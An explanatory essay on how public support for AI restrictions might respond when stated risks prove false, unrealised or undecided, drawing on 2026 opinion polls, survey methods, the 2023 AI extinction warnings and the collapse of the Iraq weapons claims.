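# Public support for AI restrictions and how it responds to changes in claimed risk

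## What does it mean for the case behind a restriction to fail?

A restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that limits how people may build, release or use the technology. Restrictions range from safety standards and licences to a pause in development or a ban. Those who propose one usually give the public a reason, the stated justification. For AI, this is often a warning of future harm, such as mass job loss, attacks that use AI, loss of human control over the systems, or human extinction. Some people support a restriction because they believe the warning. It is less clear how they respond when the warning proves false, when the predicted date passes without the harm, or when nobody can tell whether the warning was right. No study has yet tracked support for an AI restriction as its main justification collapsed. The nearest evidence comes from wars that governments justified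 with false claims, regulations against dangers that later shrank, and false alarms, which can be compared with polls and experiments on AI.

Suppose a legislature requires a licence for the most powerful AI systems because scientists have warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Five years pass without one. Companies that pay for the licences argue that the scientists were wrong, while supporters of the law reply that the licences worked or that the danger still lies ahead. All three explanations are consistent with five years without a catastrophe, so a voter with no other evidence cannot tell which is right.

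Warnings of this kind reached governments in 2023. In March more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May more than 350 people signed a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). The signers included the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI research. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) report in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that by then Downing Street had invoked the extinction risk and a White House document on AI strategy had mentioned it, though they thought the people in control of AI a greater danger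 than the technology. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, later repeated the signers' warning to the European Parliament, according to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind such claims.

### The 2023 note of caution

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement, Sean_o_h posted "A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage" on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's time and money. Sean_o_h is the username of the director of the AI:Futures and Responsibility Programme at the University of Cambridge, so the caution came from someone who shared the signers' concern.

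His worry was that the campaign had been "too successful too soon". He thought AI able to threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps more than twenty or thirty, but press coverage left lay readers expecting it much sooner. He then imagined 2028 on that slower timetable. Humanity has survived, and the public has seen both the benefits that companies promised and the smaller harms that AI ethics researchers had been describing. The alarm of 2023 looks a bit silly, like the alarm over *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that warned of economic and population collapse. But the period of greatest risk is only beginning, and campaigners need action from politicians who remember how foolish the last ones to act looked.

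Sean_o_h did not call the campaign a mistake, and he accepted that humanity might need this much support this early. His main advice to campaigners was to say that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive and that it may well take more than a decade, and to avoid antagonising AI ethics researchers, who might appear in five years to have been right. He suggested working with those researchers on measures both groups want, such as outside testing of AI systems, licensing and legal liability. In a later comment he conceded that hedging could weaken the message if the danger was near, but he thought most of his other suggestions had little downside.

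The commenters disagreed about how people would react in the years before the decisive kind of AI arrived. One expected that even if it were twenty or thirty years off, the systems of 2033 would be impressive enough for people to sense that more was coming, so few would accuse the campaigners of 2023 of crying wolf. Sean_o_h rated this "plausible-to-likely" and called it a strong counter-argument to his own concern. Another commenter thought that people would benefit from these systems, see no large-scale harm, and be readier to say that the campaigners had slowed down something wonderful. If opposition to AI grew anyway, this commenter expected the cause to be jobs and misinformation, and feared that the opposition would limit products on the market while the riskier research went on. Someone else replied that the public was unlikely to come to think AI free of risk, since the more AI enters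 daily life, the more often it plays a part in something bad.

Commenters also asked for historical evidence. One noted that people have kept listening to campaigners against nuclear weapons since the 1960s, though there has been no nuclear war, and to climate campaigners since the 1990s, though the worst predicted effects have not occurred. A reply added that people who forecast disaster from the repeal of net neutrality, the American rule that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic, seemed to have faced no consequences when the disaster did not come. These are impressions based on cases that came to mind. Sean_o_h agreed that how much weight his worry deserves depends on a deeper study of how past predictions of doom affected the credibility of those who made them.

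His test year is still ahead, and so far public attention has moved the other way. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hinton's warning in May 2023, when there was no public backlash for it to draw on, with warnings in 2026, and placed the turning point around February 2026. Part of the difference is opposition to data centres, which were not a political issue in 2023. Someone who dislikes data centres may be more receptive to a warning about extinction without believing it any more firmly.

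### Four kinds of failure

People say a warning "failed" in several different situations. For example, a town might ban lorries from an old bridge because its engineer has warned that it could collapse.

- A discredited claim is one that evidence has shown to be false, or false when its sponsors made it. The engineer reported a crack in the main beam, and a second inspection finds that there never was a crack.
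- An unrealised claim is a prediction whose date has passed without the predicted harm. The engineer said that the bridge would fall by spring if lorries kept crossing it. Drivers ignored the ban all winter, and in spring the bridge stands.
- An undecided claim is a prediction that events so far can neither confirm nor refute, often because it has no date. The engineer said that the bridge would fall one day.
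- A prevented harm is one that the restriction itself stopped. The engineer was right, the drivers obeyed, and the bridge stands because the lorries stayed off it.

If a town bans traffic from a bridge because of a reported crack and the bridge does not fall, residents cannot tell from that alone whether the ban prevented a collapse or the bridge would have stood anyway. Unless an inspector finds that the crack never existed, a prevented harm looks the same as a failed claim, a difficulty known as the prevention paradox. Telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the outcome, such as a test of the beam or a comparison with a similar bridge in a town without a ban.

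The best-known discredited claim in this field is that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction, which the American and British governments used to justify the invasion of 2003. But a warning isn't always discredited when the harm fails to occur. As the Substack author worldspiritsockpuppet points out, the boy who cried wolf was lying, but people now use the phrase for anyone whose honest alarm comes to nothing. Honest alarms should often come to nothing, because acting on an alarm can be worthwhile even when an attack is unlikely. If acting costs *c*, a wolf attack on the unguarded flock would cause a loss *L*, and the probability of an attack is *p*, then acting is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *c*, or *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, the threshold is one in a hundred, and a shepherd who acts right at the threshold should expect ninety-nine false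 alarms for each wolf. A night without an attack therefore doesn't show that someone who put the chance at one per cent was wrong. This calculation leaves out any effect of false alarms on the neighbours' willingness to come and help.

A prediction can become unrealised only if it has a date. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* that building a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth, with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*. More than fifty years earlier, Ehrlich had said that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". Those fifteen years ran out in the 1980s, so his claim is unrealised. Yudkowsky gave a condition but no date, so his claim stays undecided until somebody builds such a system. Even *The Limits to Growth*, which Sean_o_h used as shorthand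 for an embarrassing prophecy, is a doubtful example of an unrealised prediction. *Notes on The Limits to Growth and surrounding material*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites a 2008 paper by Graham Turner, who compared the book with thirty years of data and argued that the world had kept close to one of its scenarios.

Unsettled claims frustrate the people who have to answer them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that critics accused their company, Mechanize, of work that would destroy the world, yet offered no standard argument or single text they could respond to. A reader on the EA Forum objected that they were demanding empirical evidence and refusing to count any other kind. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from 2025, proposes that people who fear AI catastrophe stop and reconsider if the situation in 2028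 feels much as it did in 2025. A commenter answered that most people with short forecasts were thinking of 2032 to 2037 and expected nothing terrible by 2028, so they would learn little from a quiet 2028. The post also raises a difficulty with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. If the scenario does not come about, its defenders can argue that the publicity changed what people did, which makes it hard to tell whether the claim was wrong or the harm was prevented.

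Claims with dates can also become undecided again. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, an EA Forum post, gives examples from 2025. The target year behind *AI 2027* had moved to 2029, and the forecast for human-level AI on the prediction site Metaculus moved from 2030 to 2033. In March, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by September. In September he said this was true within Anthropic and some other companies, then, under questioning, that it was true of many teams but not all. The post treats this as evasion, and for 2025 that is fair. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a forecaster can miss the date and still be broadly right about the direction.

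Sometimes it is unclear what the claim was. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he signed the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 without believing that AI could cause extinction. He took it to mean that AI was a serious risk of the same order as pandemics and nuclear war. If signers read the statement so differently, the public can hardly agree on which event would prove it wrong.

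### Four things that may fall

When a justification fails, at least four things can change, and they need not change together. People may stop believing the claim, and support for the policy may fall. People may also trust the person who made the claim less, which matters when that person issues the next warning. The legislature may repeal the rule or leave it in place.

In the bridge example, residents might stop believing in the crack within a week of the second inspection. Those who have come to like quiet nights might still want the lorries kept out. Some residents would never believe the engineer again, while others would forgive an honest mistake. The by-law would stay in force until the council voted to remove it, and the council might have no reason to hold a vote.

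Some of the disagreement under the 2023 post comes from confusing these, and the following three points could all be right. Sean_o_h was worried mainly about trust, since scientists and politicians had staked their reputations on the warning. The commenter who expected impressive systems in 2033 was thinking about the belief that AI is important. The example of the nuclear campaigners is also about trust, and leaves open whether any government adopted the policies they wanted.

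Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World Redux* (2025), a hostile account of the 1970s debate about economic growth, offers a rough historical illustration. The forecast famines never came. Most European politicians thought it political suicide to adopt the plans of Sicco Mansholt, a European Commission president who wanted to end growth. In 1980 Jimmy Carter lost heavily to Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against Carter's environmental pessimism. The harshest policies got nowhere, but over the following decades mainstream politicians took up milder versions of the same ideas, such as sustainability and the circular economy. This is thin evidence that the failed predictions caused the political changes. Inflation and the hostage crisis in Iran also hurt Carter, and a voter can favour recycling without ever having expected a famine.

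### How researchers measure the change

A poll of about 1,000 people can estimate support at one point in time to within roughly three percentage points either way, if the sample resembles the population. Two polls, one before a claim fails and one after, show whether overall support has changed but not which people changed their minds. If support for the lorry ban drops from 60 per cent to 50, perhaps a tenth of the town stopped supporting it, or perhaps 25 per cent stopped while 15 per cent started.

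A panel survey can tell these apart because researchers question the same people more than once. It can also show whether the residents who stopped believing in the crack are the ones who stopped supporting the ban. Even then, the cause remains uncertain. Support may have fallen because a popular shop closed in the same months for lack of deliveries. Or the mayor's party may have turned against the ban, and its voters may have stopped supporting it first and then stopped believing in the crack to fit their new position.

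In a survey experiment, the researchers control who hears the news. They split participants at random into two groups, tell one that the second inspection found no crack, tell the other nothing about it, and ask both whether they support the ban. Because the split is random, the groups should be alike on average in party, age, temperament and everything else, so the effect of the news is support in the uninformed group minus support in the informed group. If each group has 1,000 people, and 58 per cent of the uninformed group and 52 per cent of the informed group support the ban, the effect is six points. If the news had no effect, chance would produce a gap of more than about four and a half points only one time in twenty, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the news changed support. Of the three methods, only this one isolates the effect of the failed claim.

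Such an experiment measures the effect of reading about the failure, usually a few minutes earlier and from a researcher with no stake in the matter. Outside an experiment, a failure takes months, during which party leaders and newspapers argue about whether it is a failure at all. Some participants may also have heard the news before the experiment began, which narrows the difference between the groups and makes the effect look smaller than it was. With AI, the most serious warnings are still unresolved, so researchers can't truthfully tell participants that those warnings have failed. They can ask people to imagine a future in which the warnings have failed, or vary the size of the risk that each group reads about, but neither is the same as seeing a warning fail.

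## How many people want AI restricted, and for what reasons?

In American polls from 2026, most people want AI restricted. These polls give a baseline for measuring any later fall in support, because they were taken while the most serious warnings were still unresolved. The level of support depends on the proposed measure and the alternative the pollster offers. In one survey, 21 per cent of voters backed a ban in one question and 63 per cent backed the same ban in another.

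### Four polls from 2026

The AP-NORC Center, run by The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Another 27 per cent answered "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The centre draws respondents from a panel whose members NORC selects at random instead of taking volunteers. The Associated Press and NORC pay for the series themselves, as AP-NORC (2026) states in the results of its July poll. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still not support a particular law to restrict it.

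Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,202 adults conducted between 24 and 27 September. Eighty-six per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Respondents also chose from four answers about what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent said they should slow down.

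In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News, conducted between 16 and 18 September, very few wanted to stop AI completely (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries, so the most common answer was to slow AI down rather than stop it.

The fourth poll has the most detailed questions and the least neutral sponsor. The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, designed and ran its own survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Its announcement of an earlier poll, from January, included a call for AI legislation "now" from an officer of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group (AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026)). The June sample came from online panels that people join voluntarily, so the stated margin of error of 4.2 points, which assumes random selection, is only a rough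 guide. The institute published the full wording of every question, which makes its results easier to examine than most.

The share who say AI is moving too fast varies across other polls. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71 per cent from an Economist/YouGov poll in May, while Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported half of voters in September. That gap is much too wide for chance alone. The pollsters questioned adults in one case and voters in the other, and may have offered different answers. On regulation, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66 per cent for more and 12 per cent for less in October. People still ranked AI behind inflation and the economy as a priority for the president and Congress.

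### Standards, pauses, bans and data centres

Two more polls help compare specific measures. In September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban "superintelligent" systems that could outthink people and resist being shut down. In the other poll, University of Pennsylvania researchers questioned 1,320 adults from a probability panel between 16 June and 19 July for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

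| Measure | Alternative on offer | Poll | For the measure | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if AI slows | Oppose | Quinnipiac University | 86% | 9% |
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | AI Policy Institute | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | AI Policy Institute | 66% | 21% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | AI Policy Institute | 63% | 17% |
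| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | Oppose | Data for Progress | 68% | 25% |
| No new data centres in the community | Data centres with no AI rules | AI Policy Institute | 57% | 21% |
| No new data centres in the community | Data centres with AI guardrails | AI Policy Institute | 38% | 47% |
| Oppose new data centres in the area | Support them | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 61% | 14% |

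Several of these are forced choices, in which people must pick one of two policies or say that they are not sure. People may pick a policy they don't much like because the other is worse. The ban on more powerful AI is an example. If the answers to the two questions are comparable, at least two thirds of the voters who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards. In its report, the institute interprets the 63 per cent more as a refusal of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition, and the numbers support that interpretation.

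The word "ban" is also misleading here, because the full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes a pause. It would make more powerful systems illegal "for the time being", until research proves that they would be safe. Across the polls, support for some form of pause is about two thirds when the only other choice is to reject it or have no regulation, and between a fifth and a third when a milder restriction is on the list. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64 per cent of 2,000 adults wanted an "immediate pause" until advanced AI was proven safe. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, sponsored that survey, and the firm Bryson Gillette carried it out. Its close match with the Data for Progress result is weaker confirmation than it looks, because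 both polls asked about a pause without offering anything milder.

Data centre limits show the same pattern, but the worries behind it are different. A third of the voters who would have refused a data centre without AI rules did not refuse one with guardrails, which included job protections and AI safety requirements but nothing about electricity or water. Yet when Quinnipiac asked about data centres in March, the objections were mostly local. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65 per cent opposed one in their community, with 72 per cent citing electricity costs and 64 per cent water use. In the autumn, a Quinnipiac poll of voters found that 85 per cent of Democrats, 76 per cent of independents and 55 per cent of Republicans were opposed, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters,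 poll finds* (2026). Opposition based on electricity bills and water could persist even if the warnings about AI itself were discredited.

How a poll describes its options can matter as much as which options it offers. The AI Policy Institute says that its central questions included the counterargument, but the question that produced 78 to 8 did not. It described standards as a way to stop AI from helping to build bioweapons or escaping human control, and it described no regulation only as leaving all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Neither description mentioned slower innovation or competition with China. When the institute gave both sides' arguments and asked for support or opposition, 59 per cent backed government testing for national security risks, 65 per cent a formal safety review and 71 per cent mandatory tests before release. These are different measures, so the wording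 can't account for the whole drop, but the results suggest that around two thirds is a safer estimate of support for standards than four fifths.

Offering a middle answer also changes the results. In February and March, 65 per cent told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 per cent said about the right amount and 8 per cent said too much. Around the same time, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked a yes-or-no question about whether the government was doing enough, and 74 per cent said no. Some people who are roughly content will say no if they can't choose "about right". The gap was larger on questions about harm. In September, 53 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup (2026) asked about society in general and let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In that poll, 52 per cent chose the middle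 answer and 39 per cent said more harm.

Surveys tend to find the most support for restricting AI when they ask people to agree or disagree with a single statement. The AI Policy Institute read voters a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it, and 84 per cent agreed. People are inclined to agree with statements that sound reasonable, and this one contains two claims, so someone who doubts the risk but likes cautious lawmakers cannot answer accurately. Agreement with a single statement can also leave a person's overall view unclear. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 per cent agreed that it will have valuable ones.

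The gap between the parties also depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little. People answering the second question may also have been judging the government, which was led by a Republican president.

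### The reasons people give

Concerns about jobs come up most often. In June, 71 per cent of respondents told Pew Research Center (2026) that they expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, while 5 per cent expected more jobs. A Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) found that 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be an extremely or very important aim of government AI policy, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. One respondent to that poll, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving lorries.

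People worry more about the misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News found the same order, though most people worried about both. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38 per cent were also very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That poll followed several weeks of news about rogue AI agents, and its wording, "could potentially threaten", makes it easy to express some concern. When the Future of Life Institute asked people to rate reasons against developing advanced AI, the highest-rated ones involved extinction, people becoming enfeebled and the concentration of power. It had first given them a short description of "superhuman AI", which probably made those reasons easier to think of.

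Annenberg's researchers asked about a wider range of effects. For each of thirteen areas, people said whether AI's impact over the next ten years would be positive, negative or equally both. The researchers split the areas between two waves of the survey, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Area | Positive | Negative | When asked (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% | Feb–Mar |
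| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% | Feb–Mar |
| Education and skill development | 29% | 40% | Jun–Jul |
| The economy | 19% | 38% | Feb–Mar |
| The creative arts | 22% | 43% | Feb–Mar |
| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% | Feb–Mar |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% | Feb–Mar |
| Environmental protection | 15% | 48% | Jun–Jul |
| US competition with China | 5% | 43% | Feb–Mar |
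| Accuracy of news and information online | 12% | 51% | Jun–Jul |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% | Jun–Jul |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% | Jun–Jul |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% | Jun–Jul |

The bottom rows don't show why most people want more regulation, because the researchers never asked them. Someone can expect AI to damage privacy but think that no law will prevent it. Someone else may give gloomy answers in every area and ask for more rules because they dislike AI in general, not because of any one fear. The list also leaves out loss of control and extinction, so neither could appear in the results.

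Age differences cast doubt on the idea that fears about jobs or the environment are the main source of support for regulation. In the summer survey, 69 per cent of adults under 30 expected a negative effect on jobs, against 50 per cent of those aged 65 and over. For the environment, the figures were 67 and 35 per cent. Yet the younger group was barely more likely to say that the government had done too little, at 74 per cent against 70 per cent. Party differences fit the idea better, since Democrats were both more worried about the environment than Republicans and more dissatisfied with the government's efforts. Comparisons between groups can cast doubt on an explanation, but establishing one takes an experiment. The experiments on AI warnings belong with the evidence on how opinion has changed over time.

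Some people may support AI restrictions on the principle that humans should make certain decisions. Because this principle is not a prediction, events could not prove it wrong. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make final decisions without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

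### Opinion outside the United States

The widest comparison comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first asked how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. The average answer was above the midpoint in every country, highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States and lowest in India and South Africa.

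They then ran a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, relied on either government or companies, and worked at either national or international level. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each feature changed a proposal's chance of being chosen. People chose proposals that favoured safety about 56% of the time and those that favoured innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

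The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to rule out chance. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. The 12-point gap is much smaller than the margins in the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions, partly because every proposal in the experiment was some form of regulation.

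People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support regulation and leaned further towards safety. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that opinion on AI may resemble opinion on nuclear power, which has shifted with perceived risk and major events. If so, support for regulation could fall as AI comes to seem less dangerous. However, they did not vary how risky AI seemed, so the link may instead arise because people who already like strict rules are quicker to see risks.

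Left-right ideology made no difference to support for regulation in their study. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found otherwise in Germany, using telephone interviews with 1,506 people that the government's press office had commissioned in June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The interviewers also asked people who saw AI as a risk to explain why in their own words. Their answers fell into five groups, none of them dominant even in the summer of the extinction statement: jobs, loss of control, misuse and weak regulation, data and misinformation, and effects on society.

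### How firm are these opinions?

Many people who want more regulation of AI know little about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 253 people had not used AI in the past month, and 47 per cent of them had heard little or nothing about it. Yet 71 per cent of non-users said that the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 63 per cent of heavy users, and only 2 per cent were unsure. More people were unsure about the harder question of who should regulate AI. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33 per cent of all respondents and 42 per cent of non-users were not sure.

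The same people also gave different answers a few months apart. Annenberg's researchers questioned 1,241 people in both waves and calculated the correlation between their two sets of answers, where 1 means that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 means that the two sets were unrelated. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for data centres. It was only 0.66 even for how often people used AI, which is a matter of habit. Some of the change was genuine, since opposition to data centres rose by about 12 points between the waves. The researchers published no correlation for the question about regulation.

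Knowing more about AI does not seem to make people less willing to regulate it. In the seven-country study, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation, and the Future of Life Institute found that its better-informed respondents wanted tighter safeguards. The best test is a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, which gave people a briefing and then the strongest arguments on each side before asking for their views. One proposal was to test and audit AI that makes important decisions about people. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against this convincing, but 79 per cent still wanted such programs to pass a government test before use, almost the same as the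 81 per cent in 2024.

That is fairly strong evidence that support can withstand a good argument about the downsides of restrictions. The objections quoted in the program's summary were that caution will hurt innovation and that companies can respond to risks faster than the government can, both of which could be true even if the danger is real.

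## What happened to support for the Iraq war when no weapons were found?

In late March 2003, 71 per cent of Americans supported the Iraq war, which their government had justified largely by saying that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological or chemical weapons). Searchers found no stockpiles, and by December 2007 only 36 per cent thought the decision to use force had been right. Support took almost five years to roughly halve, and much of the fall came after most people knew that the search had found nothing.

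### What the public heard, and what it already thought

President George W. Bush began making the case for war in his January 2002 State of the Union address. In August Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had weapons of mass destruction, and in October Congress authorised the use of force. The administration also said repeatedly that Iraq had ties to al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Later investigations found no factual basis for either claim, according to Pew Research Center's *A Look Back at How Fear and False Beliefs Bolstered U.S. Public Support* (2023).

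Some officials admitted they were uncertain. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said that nobody could be sure how quickly Iraq might acquire a nuclear weapon, but that the United States should not wait for a "mushroom cloud" to find out. This argument depends only on the chance of disaster being large enough, so a failed search for weapons does not strictly refute it. But most Americans held more definite beliefs. In October 2002, 65 per cent told Pew Research Center that Saddam was close to having nuclear weapons, and another 14 per cent volunteered that he already had them. In the same month, 66 per cent thought he had helped the 11 September terrorists, which Bush never publicly alleged.

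Gershkoff and Kushner, in *Shaping Public Opinion* (2005), traced that second belief to the way Bush spoke. They coded 13 speeches he gave between September 2002 and May 2003. Twelve mentioned terrorism and Iraq in the same paragraph, and ten did so in the same sentence. In a longer run of 22 speeches, terrorism came up 12.2 times on average and weapons of mass destruction 2.3 times. They concluded that the link to 11 September had won the public over and that the weapons had mattered much less. If so, the failure to find weapons undermined only the smaller part of the case. But the two claims are hard to separate by counting words, because Bush sometimes combined them. Three times in this period, he asked his audience to imagine the hijackers carrying weapons that Iraq had given them.

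Polling also suggested that the secretary of state, Colin Powell, changed minds when he presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003. A few days before the speech, 38 per cent of people polled by the *Los Angeles Times* said the government had produced enough evidence of a link between Saddam and al-Qaeda. When the newspaper questioned the same people after the speech, 68 per cent said so. Ten per cent said the speech had turned them from opponents of war into supporters.

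Some of the support for a war came before these claims, however. Gershkoff and Kushner argue that support became high only after Bush had tied Iraq to terrorism for about a year, but their chart of opinion starts in September 2002, and earlier polls already show high support. *Public Opinion on the War with Iraq* (2005), a collection of polls by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, includes an ABC News/Washington Post series in which 78 per cent favoured military action in November 2001. Support in that series fell to 57 per cent by mid-January 2003 and recovered to 67 per cent on the day of Powell's speech. *With 20-Year Hindsight, Public Opinion and the Iraq War* (Smeltz, 2023) reports that 74 per cent told Gallup in February 1999, before the 2001 attacks, that they would support using force to remove Saddam. Many people seem to have wanted Saddam gone before they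 heard the reasons given in 2002, and those people had less to reconsider when the reasons failed.

Before the war, people attached conditions to their support. In January 2003, Pew Research Center's *Public Struggles with Possible War in Iraq* (2003) reported that the public was reluctant to fight unless United Nations inspectors found hidden weapons. In a Newsweek poll that month, about four in five people said they would support an attack with major allies and full United Nations backing, but only about a third would support the United States acting alone without the United Nations. The inspectors found no hidden weapons and the Security Council never approved the invasion, yet a large majority supported it once it began. AEI warned that hypothetical questions are not always a reliable guide to opinion, and in this case people were more willing to go to war without evidence than they had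 said.

### The search and the findings

Soon after the invasion began on 19 March, Pew Research Center (2003) noted that nearly every major pollster had found support between 70 and 79 per cent, however the question was worded. On 9 April, as Baghdad fell, 76 per cent told Gallup that the situation in Iraq was worth going to war over.

By the end of June, the share who thought Iraq worth a war had dropped to 56 per cent. Moore (2003), in *Fewer Say Iraq Worth Going to War Over*, reported for Gallup that the share confident that the United States would find weapons had fallen from 84 per cent in late March to 53 per cent. Part of the drop in support would probably have happened even if weapons had been found, because people tend to rally behind a war when it starts. The drop took support back to roughly where it had stood before the fighting, at 53 per cent in early January. Support had risen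 in a similar way in 1991, from 46 or 47 per cent in the weeks before the Gulf War to 71 per cent once it was under way.

When no weapons were found, fewer Americans were certain that Iraq had had them, but most still thought it likely. Gallup's *Americans Still Think Iraq Had Weapons of Mass Destruction Before War* (2003) compares polls from February and June. The share who were certain that Iraq had biological or chemical weapons fell from 56 to 43 per cent, while the share who thought it at least likely fell from 94 to 86 per cent. The share certain that Iraq had ties to al-Qaeda barely changed (39 per cent, then 40). Thirty-one per cent thought the administration had deliberately misled the public, including 48 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans.

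Some people wrongly believed that weapons had been found. Kull, Ramsay and Lewis (2003), in *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War*, measured such false beliefs in a series of national polls. In May 2003, 34 per cent of respondents said that the United States had found weapons of mass destruction, and 22 per cent said that Iraq had used chemical or biological weapons in the war. By late June, after weeks of news coverage about the missing weapons, the share who said that weapons had been found was 23 per cent.

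In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the American search for weapons, told the Senate that the expectation of stockpiles had been wrong. In October his successor, Charles Duelfer, reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The commission that investigated the 11 September attacks found no evidence of cooperation between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

Soon after Kay spoke, the polling firm Ipsos reminded people that the American and British governments now saw "little or no evidence" of the weapons, and asked whether the United States should not have gone to war or whether other reasons justified it. Roll Call's *International Opinion Remains Split Over War's Justification* (2004) reports that 66 per cent of Americans said there were other reasons and 32 per cent said the war should not have happened. The question made it easier to keep supporting the war, because it offered other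 reasons as an answer and did not ask people to name any. Even so, the responses show people replacing a discredited claim less than a year after the invasion.

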